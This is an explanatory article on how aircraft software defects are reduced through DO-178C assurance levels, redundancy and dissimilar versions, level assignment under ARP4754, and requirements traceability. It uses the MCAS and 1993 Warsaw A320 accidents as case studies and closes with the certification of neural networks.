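# How reviews, tests, redundant versions and different hardware reduce software defects in aircraft systems

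## Software defects in aircraft and the defences against them

Modern airliners depend on software for flight control, engine control, navigation and cockpit displays, and a mistake in some of those programs could destroy the aircraft. Manufacturers use several defences together. People who did not write the software review it. Engineers record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, run those tests, and compare the compiled program with its source code. Some aircraft also carry several programs that were written separately from one specification and run on different processors, and the system compares their outputs in flight.

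The common rulebook is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, known in Europe as ED-12C. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it and published it in December 2011, continuing a series that began in 1982. DO-178C is guidance, not law, but aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that software complies with their regulations. The European Union's regulator, EASA, expects a manufacturer who takes that route to satisfy every objective that applies to the software's grade (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*).

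### Defects and worn parts

A pump seal or a computer chip usually starts out sound and breaks later. Nobody can predict when a particular unit will break, but engineers can work out a rate by counting breakages over many units. A mistake in a program, by contrast, is already there when the aircraft leaves the factory and stays until someone corrects it.

The United States regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes errors from failures in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). An error can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. Errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures. A software defect, which many engineers call a fault, is such a mistake in the requirements, design, code or compiled program. A software failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when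 some input or internal state triggers the defect.

In an invented example, a routine stores the height of the destination runway in feet above sea level, using a 16-bit number format that cannot hold negative values. The routine works at almost every airport, but Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lies 11 feet below sea level, and the format turns −11 into 65,525. Every aircraft of the type has carried the defect since its first flight, but the routine first fails when one of them flies to Amsterdam, and it will fail on every later flight there. Replacing the computer with a spare doesn't help, because the spare holds the same program.

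The example also shows that a program's failure rate depends on where it is used. With the same program, an airline that never serves low-lying airports would see no failures, while an airline based in Amsterdam would see them on about half its flights, one each time an aircraft came home.

Carrying more than one of each component is a well-tried defence against hardware failure. Suppose three identical computers calculate the same command, and a voter passes on any value that at least two of them agree on. Each computer fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ in any flight hour, independently of the others. The system loses its majority only if two or more fail in the same hour, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is about 3,300 times lower than the probability that a single computer fails.

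If all three computers run the runway routine, each produces 65,525 on the approach to Schiphol, so the vote is unanimous and the wrong value goes through. If the triggering input occurs with probability q per hour, the system fails with probability of about 3p² + q. With q at one in a million, the total is 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, and the shared defect accounts for 97 per cent of it. Adding a fourth and a fifth identical computer would shrink the 3p² term but leave q unchanged.

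The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, and it lists mistakes in requirements, design and implementation among the possible common causes. Therefore, if three computers fail together because of one shared defect, their failures count as a single failure. With narrow exceptions, the regulations do not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

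### Failure conditions and software levels

How much checking a program needs depends on the harm its failure could do. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the FAA grades these conditions in five steps, from no safety effect to catastrophic. Each step corresponds to a software level, from E up to A, which is assigned in a separate safety assessment before the DO-178C work begins.

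| Software level | Worst failure condition | Typical effect | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that need reviewer independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
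| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload; some discomfort | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | 0 | 0 |

The counts come from *What is DO-178C?*, a guide by the engineering-software company Ansys. An objective is a result that the project must demonstrate, and the developers choose the method. Reviewer independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the same totals but puts the number of objectives needing independence at 33, 21, 8 and 5. These numbers differ from Ansys' by three at every level, so the change from each level to the next is the same in both sources.

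The steps between levels are uneven. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. At level D, developers essentially have to show that the software's top-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft system needs, and that the compiled program meets those requirements. Level C also covers the detailed requirements, software architecture and source code in between, and has more than twice as many objectives.

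Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the program, three concern whether engineers can verify the requirements and design, and one requires tests that exercise every outcome of each decision in the code. The larger change at level B is that 13 more objectives require a second person to do the checking. Level A adds two objectives, a stricter measure of test coverage and a check of the compiled program against its source, and requires a second person for another 12. The people who wrote a level C program may therefore do most of its verification themselves, which level A does not allow.

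### The one-in-a-billion target

Regulators set numerical limits on the probability of failure for aircraft systems as a whole. The FAA allows an average probability per flight hour of about 10⁻³ for a minor failure condition, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a catastrophic one.

That last figure comes from a rough calculation. In the 1960s the British authorities who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, so they allowed all systems together one per ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982,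 and the values have not changed since.

The target thus applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times in that period, on average. This fits the FAA's verbal standard, "extremely improbable", which means that the condition is not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. A hundred conditions at the limit would produce nine catastrophes on average, so the scheme works only if most conditions stay well below it. The FAA also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough where experience indicates that the failure can happen.

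These probability calculations exclude software errors. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition in force until 2024, left them out because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" remaining after development and test. The current edition has the same practical effect. Because engineers cannot test a complex system exhaustively, they may rely on development assurance, meaning planned work to find and correct mistakes. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be. Testing could not establish the failure rate either, since demonstrating 10⁻⁹ directly would take far more flying hours than any test programme can provide. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design mistakes. On a system-safety mailing list, Mike Ellims recalled hearing from senior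 FAA certification staff that they did not believe anyone could reliably calculate such a rate. Spriggs (2015), replying in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, noted that the severity of the risk, not its probability, determines which DO-178 requirements apply.

Tables of software levels nevertheless often include failure rates. The one from Rapita Systems, for example, lists 10⁻⁹ per hour for level A. This figure limits how often the catastrophic failure condition may occur, and the software is only one possible contributor to that condition. Nobody has shown that level A software itself fails less than once in a billion hours.

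It is also unclear how much confidence the objectives provide. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be sufficient for a given level. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on which objective belonged at which level. The difference between 71 objectives and 69 is best read as the settled judgement of experienced engineers, not as a measurement of how many defects remain.

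### Removing defects and containing failures

Some defences remove defects from the software before the aircraft flies, and others limit the damage when a remaining defect causes a failure. The contents list of DO-178C, which appears in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), separates the two, with reviews, tests and traceability under verification, and multiple-version software and safety monitoring under system architecture.

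Review, traceability, testing and checks on the compiled program are all forms of defect removal. A reviewer who asks what happens at an airport below sea level would find the runway defect, as would a tester who enters −11, and one correction would then fix it in every aircraft of the type. Traceability reveals requirements that no code implements and code that corresponds to no requirement. Checks on the compiled program find errors the compiler made and code it added. Defects that all these methods miss remain in the software when it enters service.

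Containment does not remove the defect. Suppose the original runway routine cannot store a negative height, but a second team has written a version that can. At Amsterdam, where the runways are below sea level, the two outputs disagree. With a third version on board, the voter might discard the bad value. With only two, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which, so the safe response is to disconnect both. Losing the output is better than using a wrong one only if another computer takes over or the crew can manage without the function. Using different processors guards against flaws in the design of a chip, but compiling the same source code for both would leave the runway mistake in each.

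The FAA's general advice on fail-safe design lists eleven techniques, including redundancy and isolation, and notes that one technique alone is seldom adequate. Yet some mistakes can get past several at once. Holloway and Graydon stress that DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so a project may follow it faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. If the specification had defined runway height as a number from 0 to 15,000 feet, the reviewer would have found the code in order, the tests would have passed, and both teams could have written routines that fail at Schiphol, which is below sea level.

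### Three meanings of "independent"

Engineers use the word "independent" for three different things, and a good deal of misplaced confidence comes from sliding between them.

Reviewer independence means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it, which is the condition in DO-178C for satisfying an objective with independence. In separate development, different teams write versions of a program from the same specification without sharing designs or code. Two events A and B are statistically independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other.

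A project can arrange reviewer independence and separate development by assigning its staff, and an auditor can confirm both from the records. These arrangements cannot guarantee statistical independence, and checking for it requires evidence about which defects, or which inputs, defeat both defences. A reviewer who trained alongside the author may well overlook the same awkward case, and two teams that have never met may make mistakes on the same hard part of a specification. For equipment in general, the FAA notes that probability estimates often assume independent failures and cautions that such independence "may not exist in the practical sense". It therefore calls for a common mode analysis, which examines whether one cause could defeat parts that the calculation treats as separate.

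The protection that two defences give together depends on how much their misses overlap, as well as on how many defects each one misses. Suppose that reviewers miss 20 of every 100 defects and that testing on its own would miss 10. If the misses are statistically independent, the miss rates multiply, and 2 defects in 100 get past both. If the 10 that testing misses are all among the 20 that reviewers miss, 10 get past both, and the review has caught only defects that testing would have caught later. If the misses do not overlap at all, no defects get past both.

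## Setting the software level and choosing the system architecture

Before anyone writes flight software, the manufacturer works out how much harm its failure could do and which other equipment would also have to fail for that harm to occur. The usual guide for both is EUROCAE's *ED-79B* (2023), which the standards body SAE International publishes as ARP4754B. It covers the aircraft and its systems, while DO-178C covers individual programs. In *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), EASA recognises ED-79B as the current standard and expects makers of large aeroplanes to apply it in full. The FAA's circular still formally recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A. However, the FAA's 2026 issues lists treat that circular as addressing the new edition's requirements, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, an article by Jama Software, which sells requirements tools.

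### Grading a function's failures

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, identify how each could go wrong, and grade how severely that would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers. They do this early, based on what each function is for rather than how it will be built, so that the results can shape the design.

A hypothetical example is the ground spoilers, panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to cut lift and press the tyres onto the runway. If they stay down and a warning light comes on, the pilots brake harder, and the engineers might grade the condition as minor. If they stay down with no warning, the pilots use up runway before they notice, and the grade is major. If the panels rise while the aircraft is still 100 feet up, it drops, and the grade is catastrophic. The worst grade sets the level of the function, so raising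 the ground spoilers is a level A function.

The FAA also asks engineers to examine each function alongside the others, because failure conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic together. If the spoilers stay down, the aircraft needs somewhat more distance to stop. If the same fault also disables the anti-skid brakes, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

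Many grades depend on what engineers expect the pilots to do. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on pilot action that needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise other safety tasks. The manufacturer must confirm that the warning appears and that pilots will recognise it and can act in time, and must consider what happens if they act late or not at all. But the FAA does not think anyone can usefully put a probability on crew error. Once specialists judge that the warning is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the pilots' response counts as successful in the analysis. A single judgement about human behaviour can therefore lower a failure condition by one or two grades, which affects every later decision.

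### Dividing a catastrophic function between two members

Suppose the spoilers have two electronic units. A controller raises the panels when it detects a landing, and a separate lock keeps the hydraulic valve shut until the aircraft is on the ground. The panels can rise in flight only if both units go wrong. SAE calls such a group of units a "functional failure set" and its parts "members". Engineers assign levels first to the functions and then to each item, a bounded piece of hardware or software such as the program inside the lock.

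The table shows the levels allowed under SAE's *ARP4754A*, the 2010 edition. According to Jama Software, the 2023 edition keeps the general principles but moves the detailed method to ARP4761A, a companion standard on safety assessment.

| Worst failure condition | One member, or members not shown to be independent | One member keeps the full level | Two members share the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
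| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or higher | Two at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or higher | Two at C, any others at D or higher |
| Major | C | One at C, the others as their own effects require | Two at D, any others as their own effects require |

The spoiler designers may thus develop the controller at level A and the lock at level C, or both at level B. No member may have a lower level than its own failure requires. A lock that jams shut keeps the panels down without warning, which is a major failure condition, so the lock needs at least level C. If the engineers had classified that condition as hazardous, the lock would need level B.

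Lowering the level of one or both programs removes relatively few objectives. By Ansys' counts, two level A programs have 142 objectives between them, compared with 133 for A plus C and 138 for B plus B. The number of objectives that require an independent reviewer falls more, from 60 to 35 or 36. Two level B programs also omit the two objectives that apply only at level A, on test coverage and the compiled program, even though the function's failure could destroy the aircraft.

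Manufacturers value this freedom. When EASA proposed listing development levels beside the probability limits in its table of safety objectives, the equipment maker Thales objected that readers would think combinations such as A, C, C or B, B, C, C were no longer acceptable. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records that the agency withdrew the change and accepted wording that lets manufacturers take credit for the system's architecture.

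The rule also needs a limit, because someone could apply it repeatedly. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a Boeing engineer's talk on the draft rule at an FAA conference, illustrates the problem with mock algebra. If A = B × B, and B can equal either B × D or C × C, then B × D × C × C would appear to equal A. SAE prevents this by requiring every subdivision to stay in the row where it started. However finely designers divide a catastrophic function, at least one member must be at level A or two at level B.

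### What the manufacturer must show first

SAE asks for two kinds of independence before it allows the lower levels. Members have functional independence when their requirements differ enough that a single mistaken or misread requirement would not make both fail. They have item development independence when their designs differ enough that a single design, coding or tool mistake would not make both fail. Using different teams, programming languages, operating systems, compilers and microprocessors helps achieve item development independence. A manufacturer that cannot tell whether two items share a source of error may not claim that they are independent.

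If two members have neither kind of separation, everything stays at level A. If their requirements are separate but they share an operating system in which a mistake could defeat both, the operating system has to be at level A. If two teams implement one set of requirements, as is usual in N-version programming, the two programs may use the lower levels but the function they implement stays at level A. In every case, engineers must check the interactions between members, and the claim that they are independent, with level A rigour.

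A mistaken requirement in one unit can also combine with a coding mistake in the other. Suppose the spoiler team develops the requirements of both units at level B, then proposes level A for the controller's program and level C for the lock's. A plus C is an allowed pair for the two programs. But the panels could also rise in flight because of a mistaken requirement in the controller, developed at B, together with a coding mistake in the lock, developed at C. SAE rejects the assignment because B plus C is not an allowed pair. Each unit has one level for its requirements and one for its program, which gives four pairs across the two units, and all four must be allowed.

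The FAA calls for a common mode analysis, in which engineers look for shared causes of failure. It covers mistakes in specification, design, implementation, manufacturing, installation and maintenance, as well as environmental effects. Companion studies cover equipment installed close together and outside events such as fire, lightning or a burst tyre.

Suppose both units in the spoiler example are programmed to treat the aircraft as on the ground when the wheels are turning. Different teams wrote the programs in different languages for different processors, and neither program contains a coding mistake. But the wheels are still turning just after take-off, so both units can treat the aircraft as on the ground while it is climbing. An analyst would miss this by comparing only the designs, but should find it by comparing the requirements. The lock could instead use a sensor that detects whether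 the landing-gear legs are compressed. The analyst would then check whether the two sensors share a power supply, and whether one technician could misadjust both in the same way.

SAE accepts members as independent when the manufacturer has minimised the common sources of error, with a rigour that matches the severity of the failure condition. This is a qualitative judgement about how the members were made, and it does not establish statistical independence. Experiments with separately written programs give reason for caution about assuming statistical independence.

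### One thoroughly verified version or several dissimilar ones

DO-178C describes multiple dissimilar versions of software as a way to avoid some common errors, but warns that the degree of dissimilarity, and therefore of protection, usually cannot be measured. Projects therefore normally make each version meet the verification objectives for its software level and treat the dissimilarity as extra protection. A project that wants to verify the versions less has to justify the change and show equivalent verification coverage.

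This is consistent with the A plus C and B plus B rules, though the two can appear to conflict. The system architecture may lower a program's level, but the program must then meet all the objectives of that level, even if the system also runs another version of it. Beland told the FAA conference that the scheme was "Not intended to be endorsement of n-version programming".

The main argument for a single version is that engineers can concentrate their effort on it. One team of specialists examines one design, and each defect needs only one correction. With three versions, each changed requirement means three redesigns and three rounds of verification. This continues for as long as the aircraft type stays in service, and it requires staff who know each language and compiler. Engineers must also decide how far the versions' outputs may differ. Two correct programs might command 4.98 and 5.03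 degrees of elevator because they round differently. If the permitted difference is too small, the system disconnects healthy equipment, and if it is too large, the system misses real errors.

Any defect that survives in a single version counts as a single failure, and regulators do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Yet SAE permits a single level A member for a catastrophic condition. In practice, the manufacturer relies on the level A process to have removed any defect that could cause a catastrophe. SAE says the authorities may ask for evidence that the independent checks were strong enough to justify this reliance.

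A second version catches some of the remaining defects, but it can also make losing the function more likely, and how much that matters depends on the function. Suppose each version has a small probability d of producing a wrong output on a given flight, and the two seldom go wrong together. A pair that disconnects when its outputs disagree will lose the function with probability close to 2d, twice the figure for one version, but will rarely pass on a wrong command. This design suits ground spoilers, where losing the function is major and a wrong command is catastrophic. An aircraft that cannot fly without its control computers would need another pair that can take over.

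For many functions, the money is probably better spent on a second member that is simpler than the first and works from different requirements, like the lock on the spoilers. It costs less to verify than another full version, and it can block the effects of some mistakes in the main program's requirements, which two faithful implementations of one specification would share. Full dissimilar versions make more sense where no simple check can tell a right command from a wrong one. This is the case in much of flight control, and manufacturers have made different choices there.

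### MCAS: a catastrophic failure graded as major

All these choices depend on the initial grade. Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they make the control column feel too light at a high angle of attack (the angle between wing and airflow). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. People often call MCAS stall protection, although Boeing said it was meant to meet the rules on handling.

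Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major in its functional hazard assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the reasoning in a safety recommendation report of September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the column, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser motor. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings such a fault would set off.

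Other evidence pointed to a more severe grade. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. During development, Boeing had also extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with about 0.6 degrees originally, but the grade stayed at major.

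The "major" classification made the design formally acceptable, even though MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and a major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A major condition also does not require the detailed safety analysis that the FAA expects for hazardous and catastrophic ones. That analysis would have traced the effects of a false sensor reading through the whole cockpit.

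On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Each time the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS reset and acted again five seconds after they released the switch. The column was also shaking to warn of a stall, and the crew had alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

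The official reviews traced this behaviour to the design and its assumptions, not to MCAS code that departed from its requirements. The code was required to move the stabiliser when the selected sensor showed a high angle, and it did. Reviewing or testing the code against that requirement would have found no discrepancy, even at level A. A second team's version, running on a different processor but reading the same sensor, would have commanded the same movement, so comparing the two outputs would not have revealed the problem.

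A catastrophic grade would have helped mainly by changing the architecture, because the ban on single failures would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. The revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

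The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in October 2019 that the certification documents had never presented MCAS for evaluation as a complete and integrated function. In 2020 Congress passed a law in response to the accidents. The FAA's 2024 circular, issued under that law, places more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

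## Writing requirements and tracing them to code and tests

Once the manufacturer has settled the software level and the architecture, engineers write down what each program must do. DO-178C divides these requirements into two layers. High-level requirements describe the program's external behaviour, and engineers develop them from the system requirements, the safety assessment and the architecture. Low-level requirements contain enough detail for a programmer to write the source code without further information.

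Designers also make choices that are not in the system requirements, such as ignoring a sensor reading until it has repeated three times. DO-178C calls the resulting rules derived requirements, which either have no direct link to a higher-level requirement or add behaviour beyond it. The developers must explain why each one exists and pass it to the engineers who assess system safety, because a choice that looks harmless inside one program can affect safety elsewhere in the system.

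Traceability is the set of recorded links between all these items. Engineers link each system requirement to high-level requirements, each of those to low-level requirements, and each of those to lines of code. They also link every requirement to the tests that check it. They follow the links downwards to look for requirements that nothing implements, and upwards to look for code that no requirement covers. The links must reach the code at level C and above, but need not at level D.

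### A worked example: the ground spoilers

Suppose the spoiler controller described earlier has two system requirements. SYS-1 is that the ground spoilers shall deploy after touchdown. SYS-2 is that the crew shall receive a warning if they do not. From SYS-1 the engineers write one high-level requirement:

HLR-1: The controller shall command the spoilers to deploy when (weight is on the wheels OR wheel speed is above 72 knots) AND thrust is idle.

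Either of the two conditions in brackets indicates that the aircraft has landed. The thrust condition keeps the panels down during the take-off run, when the aircraft has weight on its wheels and the wheels are turning fast. A low-level requirement, LLR-1, restates the rule with exact variable names and units. A derived low-level requirement, LLR-2, requires the program to accept a change in the weight signal only after three successive samples agree, because the switch on the landing gear can flicker over a bump.

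The programmer writes the following, where `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and":

```
41  deploy = (weight_on_wheels || wheel_speed > 72.0) && thrust_idle;
42  if (maintenance_switch) deploy = true;
```

Line 41 implements LLR-1. The programmer added line 42 to let mechanics raise the panels in the hangar, and told nobody. Working from the requirements, a tester prepares six cases:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheel speed (knots) | Thrust idle | Expected result |
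|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | 50 | Yes | Deploy |
| T2 | No | 50 | Yes | Stay down |
| T3 | No | 100 | Yes | Deploy |
| T4 | Yes | 50 | No | Stay down |
| T5 | No | 72 | Yes | Stay down |
| T6 | Yes, for one sample only | 50 | Yes | Stay down |

T1 to T4 show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which MC/DC, the level A coverage measure, requires for line 41. T5 would catch the error of writing "72 or above" instead of "above 72". The program passes all six tests, provided the maintenance switch is off in the test rig.

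The trace table looks like this:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1: deploy after touchdown | HLR-1 | LLR-1 | Line 41 | T1–T5 |
| Derived, with recorded reason | Derived | LLR-2 | Lines 30–36 | T6 |
| SYS-2: warn the crew | None | None | None | None |
| None | None | None | Line 42 | None |

Every cell to the right of SYS-2 is empty. Somebody forgot to write the high-level requirement for the warning, so nobody wrote the code for it or a test that could have revealed the omission. Without the warning, a failure to deploy is major instead of minor. Fixing this means writing the missing requirement, then its code and tests.

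In the last row, line 42 does not trace to any requirement. If the maintenance switch stuck on during flight, this line would make the controller command the panels up at any height, and only the separate lock could then prevent a catastrophe. The developers can delete the line or write a requirement for it, and writing one would bring the stuck switch to the safety engineers' attention. LLR-2 has no parent requirement either, but the developers declared it and the safety engineers have considered it.

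A trace table depends on the judgement of the people who fill it in. A hurried engineer could link line 42 to HLR-1 because both concern deploying the spoilers, which would hide the gap. Tools can list empty cells, but somebody has to read the requirement and the code to decide whether a link is right. No empty cell will show that the system engineers missed a requirement or wrote one that does not fit some real landing.

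### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died. The aircraft's spoiler logic resembled the example above but was stricter. The spoilers could deploy only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if both legs were compressed. The pilots could not override either rule.

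Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, and they banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. They also had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, over the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg compressed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel-speed condition did not release the spoilers sooner, because it also depended on both sides. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left leg compressed, and the wheel brakes, which required the wheels to spin up first, took effect about two seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

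The logic worked as specified. If a tester had written the Warsaw landing as a test case, with one leg compressed and the wheels turning slowly, the correct result under the specification would have been "stay down". The program would have passed, as would any other version that met the specification, and the trace table would have had no gaps.

The specification required firm evidence of a landing before the panels could rise, and there was good reason for this. But it apparently did not adequately account for landings in which only one leg is loaded, when the aircraft is on the ground but the system does not yet treat it as landed.

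Leyman (1996) pointed out in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that nobody can judge whether a suspected software effect was important without numbers. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Once the left leg had compressed, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average of 1.9 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from 170 knots, its speed when the right wheels touched, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop. It had 2,030 metres of runway left, so it might have stopped just before the end, but braking on a wet runway varies too much for a 40-metre margin to be reliable. A slower landing nearer the start of the runway would also have helped. The official investigation gave the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and found that design features limiting the use of the brakes had affected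 what the crew could do.

### How many serious defects begin in requirements

The Warsaw and MCAS accidents are memorable cases, which makes them poor evidence of how common such defects are. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) provides better evidence. It examines software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most commonly because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood the requirements for how the software had to work with the rest of the system.

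The sample probably overstates the share of requirements mistakes among all software mistakes, because it comes from integration and system testing, when programmers have already removed many simple coding errors. But the mistakes that remain at this stage matter most for safety, because they are the most likely to reach service. Two spacecraft from one organisation are a narrow base for conclusions about airliners, whose makers reuse requirements from one model to the next and have far more operating experience.

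The engineers caught these 209 errors before they could do harm in space. Testing can reveal a mistaken requirement if the testers compare the system with what the mission needs as well as with the requirements document, but it does not reveal every one. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that spacecraft engineers keep discovering requirements "into deployment and beyond". They criticise the common assumption that a good process can find every requirement at the start.

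System engineers do most of this work for aircraft. ED-79B requires them to validate requirements by checking that each one is correct and that the set is complete. They can do this by putting pilots in simulators, studying past incidents and working through unusual combinations of conditions. No method guarantees that they will think of every combination they need to consider, such as landing on a wet runway with a tailwind and on only one leg of the landing gear.

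### Why a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them through further steps of the same kind. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

The spoiler rule is simple enough to fit in a single unit of such a network. Let each condition count as 1 when true and 0 when false, and deploy the spoilers if

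0.83 × (weight on wheels) + 1.41 × (speed above 72 knots) + 2.20 × (thrust idle) > 2.9.

Idle thrust alone gives 2.20, and the two landing signs without idle thrust give 2.24. Both are too low to deploy the spoilers. Idle thrust with either landing sign gives at least 3.03, which deploys them. The unit follows HLR-1 exactly, but no requirement specifies the value 2.20. Any value from 2.1 to 2.9 would work equally well, and that range depends on the other numbers.

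An engineer can check a network with three yes-or-no inputs by trying all eight combinations, without examining its weights. A camera image has far too many possible input combinations to check, and the network may have millions of weights that all interact. Engineers can still trace the code that does the multiplying and adding, but that code is much the same whatever the network does, because the network's behaviour comes from its weights. In the committee slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE describe a design made by the machine as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

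Tracing works less well in both directions for a neural network. If training has failed to teach the network some function, the table has no empty cell to reveal the gap. If training has taught it something unwanted, there is no separate line like line 42 to find and delete. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that the usual measures of test coverage lose their value because a single test can exercise every part of a network.

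### Tracing the data instead

EASA, the European regulator, set out "learning assurance" for neural networks in a concept paper of March 2024. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained network meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before. Engineers trace requirements as usual down to the "AI/ML constituent" (the network and the software and hardware that prepare its inputs and process its outputs), and trace data below that level.

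Developers of a neural network first define the conditions in which it has to work, called its operational design domain. For a network that detects landings, these might include bank angle, wind, water on the runway and the load on each leg. The developers link these conditions to the ones specified for the whole system, then write requirements for the data: where each item came from, who labelled it and how accurately, and whether the collection covers the whole domain. They keep separate data for training the network, tuning it and running the final test. They also record every step from the raw data to the finished network, so that an investigator can find out which data produced a given version. They send any new requirements that arise to the safety engineers, as they do with other derived requirements.

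Finally, engineers convert the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour. DO-178C still applies to that software. The planned standard from SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, follows much the same sequence.

This would have only partly helped with Warsaw. Unlike a written rule, a large collection of recorded landings might include some on one leg that no requirements author had thought of. But somebody still has to label those landings as "on the ground" or "in the air", and if the engineers leave one-leg landings out of the domain, nobody will notice that the data lack them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to link the domain to the network.

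The evidence for a neural network also differs from the evidence for conventional code. An engineer can point to a line of conventional code and explain why it is there. For a network, the engineer can show that the data were suitable and the network performed well on test data, which supports a statistical claim about similar inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the planned standard focuses on the development process and puts too little emphasis on evaluating the deployed network. The FAA expects manufacturers to set requirements for properties such as the expected error and how far the output shifts when an input changes slightly, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

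### What regulators accept in late 2026

For now, the authorities are keeping learned components out of the most critical functions. EASA's 2024 paper initially excludes level A and B items from these components, so a network could not serve as the program in the level A spoiler controller. Networks trained on unlabelled data are restricted to level D. The paper also bars manufacturers from lowering the level of items inside a learned component, so they cannot use the splitting rules there to avoid these limits.

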